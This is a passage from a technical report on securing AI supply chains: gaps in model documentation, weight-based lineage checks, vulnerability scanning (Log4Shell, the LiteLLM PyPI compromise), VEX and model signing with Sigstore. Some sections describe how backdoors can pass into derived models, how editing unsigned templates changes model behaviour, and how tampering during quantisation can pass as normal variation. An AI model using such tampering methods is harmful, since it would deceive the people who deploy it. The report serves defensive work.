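The ALOHA study is much smaller but better at separating the two causes. ALOHA is another program that turns Hugging Face model cards into CycloneDX files. In February 2025, D’Avino and colleagues ran it on 312 models, a random sample of the 1,643 that had at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. It filled 2,274 of 3,744 fields, or 61 per cent. The researchers then looked through the cards for the 1,470 missing entries:

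- 1,141 (78 per cent) were nowhere on the card.
- 317 (22 per cent) were in a section where the program had not looked.
- 12 (under 1 per cent) were on cards that readers could open only after accepting certain conditions.

Publishers caused most of the gaps in this sample, but the balance varied by field. ALOHA found descriptions for 134 models, and the researchers found them for another 122 elsewhere on the models' cards. Together, these models make up 82 per cent of the sample, whereas only 0.22 per cent of models in the larger study had a meaningful description. The models in the ALOHA sample were more popular, and the two teams may have judged descriptions differently, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. The generator probably caused most of the missing descriptions in the larger study.

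The dataset gaps are more likely to be real. ALOHA found no dataset for 224 models, and the researchers found one elsewhere on the card for only 30 of them. *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) had already compared what programs and people find, using data from February 2023. Only 14 per cent of 159,132 models had a dataset tag, the label that a program can read most easily. The team then read the cards of 389 of the most downloaded models and found some information about training data in 226, of which 83 had no dataset tag.

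| Study and date of data | Models | Method | Share with dataset information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepe and colleagues, 2023 | 159,132 | Program reads tags | 14% |
| Pepe and colleagues, 2023 | 389 of the most downloaded | People read cards | 58% |
| D’Avino and colleagues, 2025 | 312 popular models | Program reads cards | 28% |
| D’Avino and colleagues, 2025 | The same 312 | Program, then people | 38% |
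| Erfan and colleagues, 2026 | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Program reads pages | 39% |

These figures cannot show a trend because the teams chose their models in different ways. The same applies to licences, which appeared for 32 per cent of models in the 2023 data, 91 per cent in the ALOHA sample and 73 per cent in the latest study. Even in the study that found the most dataset information, where people read the cards of heavily used models, about two in five models had none.

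A dataset's name may not help an investigator much either. Of the 389 cards that Pepe and colleagues read, 72 mentioned training data without linking to it. The card for gpt2-medium, for example, mentions WebText, a 40-gigabyte collection of text that its makers never released. Information about possible faults was rarer still, and only 72 of the 389 cards described any bias in the model.

Missing information can also look like a definite answer. ALOHA's sample AIBOM for a model called bitnet_b1_58-3B contains an empty list of datasets. Read literally, this means the model had no training data, when in fact its publisher just didn't list any. CISA's rule on separating unknown from withheld facts should prevent this confusion, but an extraction program usually can't determine which applies. It could at least write "not found" instead of leaving the list empty.

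### Whether the entries are true

A false entry raises a completeness score as much as a true one. To check whether entries are true, researchers have to compare them with the model itself, and only a few have tried.

Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, tested the 500 most downloaded Hugging Face models for classifying the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. They report that about 88 per cent of model authors overstated their model's performance in its card. A lower score on a new test isn't proof of dishonesty, because results depend on the test data and settings. Still, most of the discrepancies favoured the models, which is a reason for caution about any entry that a publisher would benefit from exaggerating. The study also found that 96 per cent of the cards had nothing about bias, risks or limitations.

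Lineage matters more for security, because a derived model may inherit its parent's backdoor. On Hugging Face, the base-model field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that over 60 per cent of the site's models have no documented parent, and describes a tool that tries to identify a model's parent from its weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so they remain very similar to the parent's. The tool downloads a small sample of the weights from fixed positions and compares it with samples from 37 well-known base models. On one of its measures, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool reports a conflict only when the publisher has named a parent and the weights strongly contradict it.

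Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on models whose parentage the organisations behind them had documented. The tool is meant to check the base-model field, so they couldn't use that field as the standard. It picked the right parent for all 13 models and made no false matches in 107 incorrect pairings. That is promising, but 107 pairings are too few to rule out a false-match rate of 1 or 2 per cent, which could mean many false matches on a site with nearly three million models.

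The tool also has known gaps. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's output, because the two models share no weights. Someone who deliberately rearranges the weights can defeat three of its four kinds of measurement.

Two past disputes show why a check like this would be useful. In 2024, people discovered that the Llama3-V project had copied much of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. A company that relied on the project's own account would not have known to watch for flaws in MiniCPM. In 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with a typical range of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and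 no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir do not estimate how often publishers name the wrong parent model. The evidence so far consists of a few well-known cases and a tool that could be used to look for more.

A true entry can be impossible to confirm if the record omits how the file was made. Many people run quantised models, which are compressed copies that store each weight less precisely, often in a format called GGUF. Quantised copies of well-known models were common among the 269 models that shared the top score in the study by Erfan and colleagues. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could confirm that such a file came from the model its publisher named. The obvious way is to repeat the compression and check that the result is identical. They examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories, and none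 recorded the build environment needed for this check, such as the compiler settings.

For four of these repositories, Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files anyway. Using only the cards, they could not reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit version. After they worked out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, how strongly the publisher had compressed each part, seven of the eight files they tried matched exactly on a standard PC processor. The publishers' claims about those seven were true, but nobody could have confirmed them from the cards. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so carelessness isn't the only reason for the missing information.

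### Who would pay for better records

Publishers do the work of documenting a model, but most of the security benefit goes to people who later build on it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) found that 86.0 per cent of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of cards for datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or popular datasets may simply come from organisations that have the resources to write it. In either case, someone who uploads a little-used dataset has few reasons to fill in its card. Hugging Face has tried asking volunteers to add missing base-model information by hand.

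Friedman and Leiserson see two possible sources of stronger incentives. On the supply side, developers, toolmakers and security specialists would agree on a minimum list of fields, so that one tool and one process could serve many customers. That would make records cheaper to produce, but without buyers who insist on them, the work could become an "academic exercise" with no deadline. On the demand side, governments and large companies would require AIBOMs in their contracts. If they did so before there was an agreed list of fields, each customer might ask for something different, and vendors might oppose the whole idea.

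Friedman and Leiserson recommend doing both on a fixed timetable. Their model legislation would give officials 540 days to settle the minimum elements and another 180 days to start requiring AIBOMs in government contracts, or about two years in total. Until then, contractors would need only an internal inventory. Friedman and Leiserson admit that customers would have to take the contractor's word that the inventory exists and is good enough, although laws against false claims offer some protection. A customer that receives an AIBOM is in a stronger position, because if the product contains something that isn't listed, that may itself be a breach of contract.

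Under this plan the vendor pays first and presumably passes some of the cost on to its customers. The contract wouldn't bind the volunteer who uploaded a dataset or the developer who released a base model for free, but it could influence them indirectly, because a vendor that has to account for its components has a reason to prefer well-documented ones. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to be reluctant to use a component if they can't easily find out what it is and where it came from. This pressure works only where a documented alternative of similar quality exists. A buyer who wants one of the leading commercial models, whose makers treat training data as a trade secret, has much less leverage.

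Naming the required fields in such contracts would work better than setting a minimum completeness score, which vendors could reach with placeholder text.

Hugging Face could probably do the most to make records more complete for the least money. In the ALOHA sample, the fields that the site could work out from a model's files, without the publisher's help, were among the most complete. The software library was present for 96 per cent of models and the task for 95 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for datasets. Ajibode and colleagues suggest that the site go further by scanning each model when it is uploaded and proposing values for the publisher to confirm. Publishers would then have more time to record what a scan can't determine, such as where the training data came from and what was removed from it.

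## Finding systems that contain a vulnerable component

Public catalogues of known flaws mainly cover ordinary software, so the libraries in an AI system are the easiest components to check. Researchers also write about managing vulnerabilities more than any other use of SBOMs. O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues (2025), in *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security*, reviewed 40 academic studies and found that 18 discussed this use, though 12 of those only mentioned it without explaining how to do it.

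### From advisory to fix

The search starts with an advisory, a public notice that describes a flaw and lists the affected versions. Several catalogues collect these notices. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) describes the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) as a system that adds structured information to CVE records, while the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) database organises flaws by package. OSV's arrangement suits SBOMs, which also list packages.

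Take parse-kit, the small library on which both the retailer's serving program and its training library depend. Suppose its maintainers discover that versions 1.0.3 to 1.0.12 can run an attacker's code when a function called `read_header` receives a specially written line of text. Version 1.1.0 fixes the flaw. From there, the work goes through five steps:

1. The maintainers publish an advisory with the package's name, the affected versions and the fixed version, and the catalogues copy it.
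2. A scanner, a program that compares an SBOM with the catalogues, searches the retailer's AIBOM. It finds `pkg:pypi/parse-kit` with version 1.0.8, which is in the affected range. The scanner has to compare versions number by number, because in alphabetical order 1.0.8 comes after 1.0.12 and would look safe.
3. The engineers follow the dependency graph upwards from parse-kit to the live assistant and the training machine.
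4. They judge whether an attacker could use the flaw in each place. The serving program passes part of every customer's request to `read_header`, so anyone on the internet could attack the live assistant. The training library never calls that function, so the training machine can wait.
5. They fix the live assistant and keep track of the rest. The serving program relies on web-kit 5.0.2, which accepts only 1.0 versions of parse-kit, so the engineers can't install the fix until web-kit's maintainers release an update. Meanwhile, they block suspicious requests. After the update they generate a new AIBOM from the running system and search it again.

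The search takes seconds. Judging the flaw and installing the fix can take days, and an AIBOM helps much less with either.

### The evidence from Log4Shell

Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j, tested this process in December 2021. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and an attacker who got a crafted line of text into a log could run code on the server. The flaw became public on 9 December, and less than two hours later one technology company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable servers. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, released a fix on 10 December. Nobody had a complete list of the products that contained Log4j, and one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. These details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry.

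Advocates of SBOMs often say that organisations with an SBOM found the library in a few hours while others took weeks. A review of 200 internet articles about SBOMs repeats this claim in its introduction, but not as a finding. Its sources for the claim are posts on the websites of ReversingLabs and Contrast Security, which sell software-security products. Novikov, Fucci and colleagues (2025) also write in *Policy-Driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* that organisations with an SBOM could quickly check whether they were affected, but they offer no measurements.

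The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that were using SBOMs, and "none reported having leveraged them to identify vulnerable deployments of Log4j". This finding covers only the SBOM users whose representatives the board spoke to, though some press accounts apply it to all of the nearly 80 organisations and individuals that the board consulted. The board doesn't say how many SBOM users were represented.

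The board's evidence is the stronger of the two, because the board asked people who represented SBOM users and had no product to sell. It did not hear from every user, though, so some organisation may well have found Log4j with an SBOM. The timing was also unfavourable, since NTIA had published its minimum elements for SBOMs only five months before the vulnerability was disclosed. The board blamed inconsistent fields, missing version numbers and a lack of automation for reading SBOMs. It recommended improving the tools, which suggests it still thought SBOMs could be useful.

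Even if the claim about hours and weeks is accurate, it doesn't show that SBOMs caused the faster response. An organisation that already had SBOMs in 2021 probably also had a large, well-run security team, which would have responded faster anyway. The board found that the organisations that responded best knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act. Log4Shell is therefore good evidence for keeping some kind of inventory, though it only weakly supports the claim that SBOMs in particular helped.

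A stronger reason to keep the list up to date is that organisations may have to repeat the search. Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j, and the version that organisations needed to install went from 2.15.0 to 2.17.1 in less than three weeks. A company that had updated every copy on 11 December had to find them all again. An accurate list would have let it do so in minutes, instead of checking its notes from a manual search or starting over. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

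SBOMs are still uncommon in open-source projects. In April 2025, Novikov and colleagues searched 26,823 mostly popular GitHub repositories and found SBOMs made for security or compliance in 152 (0.56 per cent). None of those SBOMs used SPDX 3.0, the version that can describe models and datasets. Companies may keep unpublished SBOMs, so the share in industry could be higher.

### How accurate the lists are

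A search can't find a library that the SBOM leaves out. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2026) found that omissions depend heavily on which file the SBOM program reads. Most projects have a project file, where developers list the libraries they chose, often with a range of allowed versions. A lock file records the exact version of every library the installer selected, including those that other libraries need.

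OpenAI's gym, a widely used library for training AI systems by trial and error, had only a project file, which named 15 libraries. Two popular SBOM programs, Syft and Trivy, each detected only the five for which developers had specified an exact version. When the researchers created a lock file for gym, both programs listed 32 libraries.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison across 2,414 open-source repositories in four programming languages. When Syft and Trivy had a lock file to read, they produced identical lists that included every library in it. Zhou and colleagues describe this as 100 per cent accuracy, but they checked the lists against the same lock file the programs had read. The result therefore shows that the programs copy a lock file accurately. The software on a real server may still differ from the lock file, for example if an engineer installed something by hand.

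Many projects have no lock file to copy, so the researchers also tried to generate the missing ones automatically:

| Language | Repositories | Already had a lock file | Success in generating the missing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 243 | 9% | 19.1% |
| Rust | 1,033 | 47% | 96.4% |
| Ruby | 757 | 21% | 76.3% |
| PHP | 381 | 20% | 54.5% |

Python did worst on both counts, which matters because developers write most AI software in it. Its success rate was low partly because the team used only one Python tool, Poetry, which doesn't work with every project. A developer who knows the project could choose a compatible tool. The retailer should save a lock file with every build and generate the software part of the AIBOM from it.

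### Why most alerts are false

An accurate SBOM doesn't guarantee useful alerts. Zhou and colleagues scanned their SBOMs with Grype and Trivy, which can also generate SBOMs. Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities in 496 repositories, and Trivy's results were nearly the same. Checking them all by hand would have taken too long, so the team selected 16 repositories, four in each language, most of them with a typical number of alerts for that language.

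The researchers confirmed only nine of the scanners' 113 alerts for these 16 repositories, so 92.0 per cent were false. The scanners had usually identified the right library and version, but the application never used the faulty part of the library. For example, they reported ten vulnerabilities in activesupport 3.0.1, a large Ruby library. Almost all concerned attacks through web requests, but the application used only a small, unrelated part of the library.

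Function-call analysis can remove many of these alerts. It traces which functions an application calls and drops any alert about a function that the application never reaches. Zhou and colleagues report that this removed 61.9 per cent of the false alerts. For a team that starts with 100 alerts, and assuming that the analysis discards no true ones, the effect would be:

| Stage | False alerts | True alerts | Total |
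|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by version | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| After function-call analysis | 35 | 8 | 43 |

The team would have less than half as many alerts to investigate, but about four in five would still be false. The paper's detailed results are slightly better than its headline figure, a discrepancy it doesn't explain. In those results, the analysis cut the total from 113 alerts to 42 and kept all nine true ones, so it removed 71 of 104 false alerts, or 68 per cent. At that rate, about 29 false alerts would remain in the example instead of 35.

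These percentages come from a small sample, and two of the 16 repositories supplied seven of the nine true alerts, so a different selection could have changed the result considerably. Function-call analysis can also miss code that a program chooses and loads while running, which the study did not examine, and so might discard a true alert, a worse mistake than keeping a false one.

Automatic analysis also depends on advisories that identify the faulty function in a form that software can read. Advisories in the database for the programming language Go do so. When Zhou and colleagues ran an automatic analysis on 12 Go projects, it cut the number of alerts from 121 to 31. Most other advisories mention the function only in prose, if at all, so someone has to read them.

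### More disclosures to check

Alerts are likely to increase because people are reporting more flaws than ever. In April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, announced changes to how it runs the database to handle record growth in CVEs. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), which cites that announcement, explores whether AI can work out a flaw's severity and type from its written description. Faster classification would help defenders sort alerts, but they would still need to find out whether their own software reaches the faulty code.

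If this growth doubled a team's alerts, the 100 in the example would become 200. Function-call analysis at the reported rate would leave about 70 false alerts and 16 true ones. The team would then have about 86 alerts to review, almost as many as the original 100, and twice as many real problems to fix.

A team in that position needs to decide what to fix first. CISA has kept a catalogue of flaws known to be under attack since November 2021, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to use each of the others. A team can combine these sources with an SBOM to put the most urgent alerts first. The sources can't show whether a flaw is dangerous in a particular system, and attackers may later start using a flaw that nobody exploits now.

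### VEX and the supplier's answer

VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a format in which a supplier states whether a known flaw affects its product. Each statement has one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. In the retailer's case, the maintainers of the training library could state in VEX that the library is not affected by the parse-kit flaw because it never calls `read_header`. The retailer's scanner could then automatically close the alert for the training library and leave the one for the live assistant open.

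This moves the work of investigating a flaw from customers to the supplier, which makes sense because the supplier has the source code and knows how its product uses each library. A customer who bought a closed product may have no way to check. The supplier can also share one answer with all its customers, so they don't each have to investigate the same flaw.

However, someone still has to determine whether each product is affected. Zhou and colleagues point out that VEX only communicates that judgement and does not check it. A supplier with many products has to examine every flaw in every library they contain, and repeat the work when a product changes. The supplier also has an interest in answering "not affected", because that avoids an urgent repair and an awkward conversation with customers.

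In *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description*, Fucci, Romano and colleagues (2025) chose 40 open-source Java projects that already published SBOMs, scanned the listed libraries for known flaws, and submitted a VEX file to each project. Maintainers accepted two files and rejected ten. The other 28 received no review during the 60-day study.

Some maintainers worried that a VEX file would soon go out of date and misrepresent the project's security, and wanted software to update it with every new SBOM. Others already used scanners and saw little need for another file. The low acceptance rate is discouraging, but the maintainers had not asked for these files, which the researchers had built from scanner results. A company whose paying customers demand VEX statements might respond differently.

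Automation may reduce the cost. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) notes that some people have lost faith in VEX as a way to cut the list of flaws to the 3 to 5 per cent that attackers could exploit, and proposes generating VEX statements from AIBOMs. AI agents might also make the judgements. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests them on 75 cases labelled by human experts, and the expense of the experts' time limited the number of cases. The agents see a project's code and default settings, but not how a particular customer has set it up. A supplier's answer has the same limitation, so even an honest "not affected" could be wrong for a retailer that has switched on an unusual option.

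### The LiteLLM attack

All of these methods start with a reported flaw. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM shows what happens before anyone reports one. LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets programs use models from many providers through one interface, and people install it about 15 to 20 million times a week.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI on 24 March. Both contained code that stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, the scanner that Zhou and colleagues tested. LiteLLM had been using Trivy to check its software for security problems, and the compromise exposed a token that let the attackers publish new versions of LiteLLM.

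PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and blocked them 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's maintainers put that time at about 40 minutes, and an early analysis counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, since it runs the download site and published its report after the other two.

During those hours, an accurate SBOM would have listed LiteLLM 1.82.8 as an ordinary component. Its hash would have matched the file on PyPI, because the attackers had put the file there. A scanner could not have matched it to the Python advisory for the attack, which came out at 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first upload (reproduced in Openwall, 2026).

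People discovered the attack by other means. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported it to PyPI, says the malicious code had a bug that made it start more and more copies of itself. This made the attack visible. Without the bug, the attackers might have kept collecting passwords for much longer.

An inventory became useful once people knew about the attack. GitLab's advisory lists the affected versions as 1.82.7 to 1.82.8 and the last clean version as 1.82.6, which is enough for a scanner to find the package. Many users would not have known to look for LiteLLM because another package had installed it. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, 2,337 packages on PyPI depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them allowed a malicious version to be installed. The count excludes packages that depended on it indirectly.

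The inventory has to cover past builds as well as the current one. Suppose the retailer's build server installed version 1.82.8 at noon on 24 March and went back to 1.82.6 the next morning. An AIBOM generated on the afternoon of 25 March would list only the clean version, even though the attackers already had the server's passwords. To find the compromised version, the retailer would need the AIBOM or lock file from each build, or its build logs. LiteLLM's maintainers published scripts that search such logs for the two compromised versions. They also told anyone who had installed either one to replace every password and key on the affected machine, because removing the package was not enough.

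Function-call analysis could also have been dangerously misleading, because a scanner that checked whether an application called LiteLLM's functions might have dismissed the alert. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module, so someone who never used the module was safe. But version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, and FutureSearch found that this happened even during installation. Checking whether a program reaches the faulty code makes sense for an ordinary flaw, but with a malicious package the urgent task is to find out whether anyone installed it.

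Lock files gave better protection than scanners on the day, because a build that used an existing lock file kept installing the older version. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations did not pin a version and so took the newest one.

PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, for example, three days, which would have been long enough in this case. But a cooldown also delays urgent fixes, a growing problem as more flaws are disclosed. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine it with vulnerability scanning. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

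### Flaws in the models themselves

Unlike the LiteLLM case, a flaw in a model's weights rarely comes with exact version numbers or an advisory that lists them. Programmers can usually identify the lines of code that cause a software flaw and the versions that introduced and removed them. But a model's bad behaviour may come from millions of weights acting together and appear only with certain inputs. There may be no corrected version to install, and fine-tuning may remove the behaviour from some derived models but leave it in others. People may also disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw. For example, a model that gives detailed chemistry answers could be useful to one company and unacceptable to another.

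Some organisations have started catalogues of AI vulnerabilities. The AI Vulnerability Database gives each flaw an identifier and a short description. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted only 40 public vulnerability entries in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The database concentrates on problems that arise during development and does not currently cover those that appear in use. A retailer that searched it for its base model would probably find nothing, and could conclude little from that about whether the model is vulnerable.

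The security company Protect AI has a much larger catalogue, organised by model rather than by flaw. In January 2026 it listed 16,977 Hugging Face models with suspected threats, including backdoors and files that may run harmful code when loaded. A defender can check the model identifiers in an AIBOM against this list, much as a scanner checks package names.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) extends the search to systems that use the listed models. The researchers looked up each model's parents and derived models on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for code containing its exact name, and looked for public applications that referred to it. The retailer traced parse-kit in the same way, but the links between models and systems are less reliable. An exact-name search misses a model that someone has downloaded and renamed, and many publishers on Hugging Face do not state which model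 theirs came from. An AIBOM that recorded the base model's original identifier and hash would help with both problems.

A model can also be at risk because of a flaw in the software that trained it. Safronov and colleagues argue that existing formats handle this poorly. For example, CycloneDX can link a known flaw to a library, but not to the stage at which a developer used the library or to the resulting model. They propose TAIBOM, which describes the training system and the running system separately, each with its own code, weights and settings. A defender who learns of a new flaw in a training library could then list the models trained with that library.

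The repair depends on which component has the flaw. If it is in the serving program, the retailer can install a new version and keep the same model. If it is in the training library, a new version protects future training but doesn't fix a model that an attacker altered through the old one. The retailer would have to find out whether anyone had exploited the flaw during training, and retrain the model if it couldn't rule that out.

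## Checking that a model has not been altered or swapped

A search by name and version won't find an altered model, because an attacker can change the weights and leave the name and version alone. To catch the change, the retailer has to check the model's files.

### From hash to signature

Suppose example-lab, the developer of the retailer's base model, publishes a hash of each file, computed with a standard method called SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so if an attacker alters the weights on their way to the retailer, the hash its engineers compute won't match the published one.

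As with any published hash, this check fails if the attacker can replace the hash too, for example by taking over the download page where example-lab posted it.

A signature closes this gap. Example-lab signs the hash with a private key that it keeps away from the download site, and the engineers check the signature with the matching public key. The attacker can still replace the weights and the hash, but can't sign the new hash without the private key. The engineers need to know beforehand which key or identity belongs to example-lab. If they copy the public key from the same page as the model, the attacker can replace that too.

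### One signature for many files

A model is usually a folder of files, so signing it takes more than one hash. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The signing program first writes a manifest, a list of every file with its hash. For base-7b it might look like this:

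```
config.json        3e1f…90ab
tokenizer.json     77c2…41de
chat-template      a90b…5c33
weights-1-of-2     d402…8e16
weights-2-of-2     0be4…77c9
```

The program then signs the manifest as a whole. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this over signing each file separately. With separate signatures, someone could combine the weights of one release with the tokenizer of another (the tokenizer splits text into the units a model reads), and every signature would still be valid. Separate hashes are useful, however, because a computer can calculate them in parallel, which saves time on large models, and a user who needs only one of several file formats can check just that one. A program can also combine the hashes into a single root hash that identifies the whole model, such as the value 51d8…a3f2 beside base-7b in the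 retailer's AIBOM.

The signature is detached, which means it is stored in its own file beside the model, so publishers don't have to change their model formats and users can verify a model without unpacking or modifying it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that a standard envelope holds both the manifest and the signature, so there is only one extra file to keep.

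A manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and metadata, which people often edit after signing. An attacker can then change the model's behavior by editing its template without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would stop this attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do so.

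### Signing by identity

The OpenSSF format accepts four kinds of signing credential: certificates from an organisation's own certificate system, self-signed certificates, bare keys, and short-lived certificates from Sigstore, a free service for signing software. With the first three, the publisher must protect a private key for as long as it is in use, because anyone who steals it can sign malicious files. Sigstore removes the long-lived key and ties each signature to a login instead. Google, which helped to develop the signing software, recommends Sigstore as the default.

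Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests signing a model as part of the training process. At example-lab, that would work as follows:

1. Training ends, and the signing program writes the manifest.
2. The program gets a token from example-lab's login service confirming that it is running as the lab's official release process. The token uses OpenID Connect, a standard way for one service to tell another who has logged in.
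3. The program creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the release process. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
4. The program signs the manifest and destroys the private key.
5. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public transparency log, which returns a proof that they are there.
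6. Example-lab uploads the model together with the signature, the certificate and the proof.

### How the log exposes changes

The log has to show that nobody has removed or rewritten an entry, without making each user download all of it. It does this with a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. With four entries, and H standing for the hash function:

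```
h12  = H(h1, h2)
h34  = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

If example-lab's signature is entry 3, the proof consists of h4 and h12. The retailer calculates h3 from the signature, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines h34 with h12 to get a root. If it matches the root the log published, the entry is in the log. The number of hashes in a proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof has about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries and about 30 for a log with a billion.

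Any change to an old entry changes the root. But a dishonest log operator could show one root to the retailer and a different one to everyone else, hiding a fraudulent signature from example-lab. Someone has to compare the roots that different people see to catch this "split-view" attack, so Google's claim that a public log makes such attacks impossible is too strong. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses the same kind of log, and its guarantee holds only if people preserve the roots and export them outside the system. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) likewise assumes enough outside monitoring to notice a log that presents different histories.

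### Verifying the model before deployment

When the retailer downloads base-7b, an engineer runs a command like this one:

```
model_signing verify base-7b \
  --signature base-7b.sig \
  --identity "release@example-lab" \
  --identity_provider "example-lab-login"
```

The third and fourth lines matter most. The engineer states who should have signed the model, instead of accepting whichever name appears in the signature. The checks then go in this order:

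1. The certificate names the expected identity, and Sigstore's certificate authority issued it.
2. The signature on the manifest is valid.
3. The log contains the signature, and its timestamp falls within the certificate's short life. This is why the signature remains usable after the certificate expires.
4. The hash of each file on the retailer's disk matches the manifest.

As a fifth check, the retailer should compare the root hash with the one in its AIBOM. Otherwise, an attacker could swap the model for an older version of base-7b with a known weakness. Example-lab signed that version too, so it would pass the first four checks.

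CoSAI advises users to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check guards against someone with access to the retailer's storage replacing the files in between. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so example-lab's signature no longer matches them. The retailer has to add its own signature to the fine-tuned model and check that signature when the assistant starts.

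### Who signs models and who checks

NVIDIA has the clearest record of adopting model signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and the catalogue marks these models with a badge. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but a user needs a signature or hash from Meta to check that they match Meta's release.

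The instructions for verifying an NGC model also have a weakness, because they tell users to download NVIDIA's certificate from NGC itself. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace the model, the signature and the certificate. A hash published on the download page has the same problem. A customer can reduce the risk by getting the certificate once through another channel and keeping it. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the danger of a compromised distributor is true only for users who know the publisher's key or identity from another source.

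Google's model hub, Kaggle, has not gone as far. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the signing format is integrated into Kaggle, but later describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, authors upload models as usual, and the hub signs each one under the author's Kaggle identity, verifies the signature and displays the result. This takes almost no effort from authors or users, but users have to trust Kaggle to identify the author, sign the right file and report the check honestly, unless they verify the signature themselves.

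Hugging Face hosted more than 590,000 models when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined it. It had no stated policy on signing, but it let publishers sign individual changes to a repository.

None of these accounts gives the share of models with a valid signature or the number of users who verify one. NVIDIA's badge and Kaggle's prototype therefore show that signing is practical on a large hub, but not that it protects many people. Verification is probably weaker than signing, because a user of NGC has to install a tool, download the signature separately, fetch a certificate and run a command, and the model works just as well if they skip these steps. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites usability studies in which whether developers adopted signing depended heavily on how well it fitted into their existing work. Sigstore proposes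 building signing and verification into hubs and training frameworks, so that nobody has to remember to do them.

### Compressed copies

Quantised (compressed) copies of a model often come from someone other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai point out that the developer's signature covers the original weights, not the compressed file. Whoever compressed the model can sign the result, but that signature would be just as valid if they had added a backdoor during compression. To connect the copy to the original, a verifier has to repeat the compression and compare the files.

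This check works only if honest people get identical files, and often they don't. Liu and Tsai compressed one model into four formats on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, using the default settings, and three of the four differed between the two machines. They differed because the compiler, the program that translates source code for a particular processor, merged a multiplication and an addition into one step on the Apple computer, which rounds slightly differently. With that merging turned off, all four formats matched. The model's quality hardly changed. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10.750 instead of 10.744.

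Until people who compress models use the same setting or record the one they used, a mismatch could come from tampering or just from using a different computer. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could pass off evenly scattered changes to up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights as ordinary variation, and a carefully targeted change escaped their statistical checks altogether. They therefore recommend exact comparison, for which the person compressing the model would sign a list of everything that went into it.

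### From the finished file to the process

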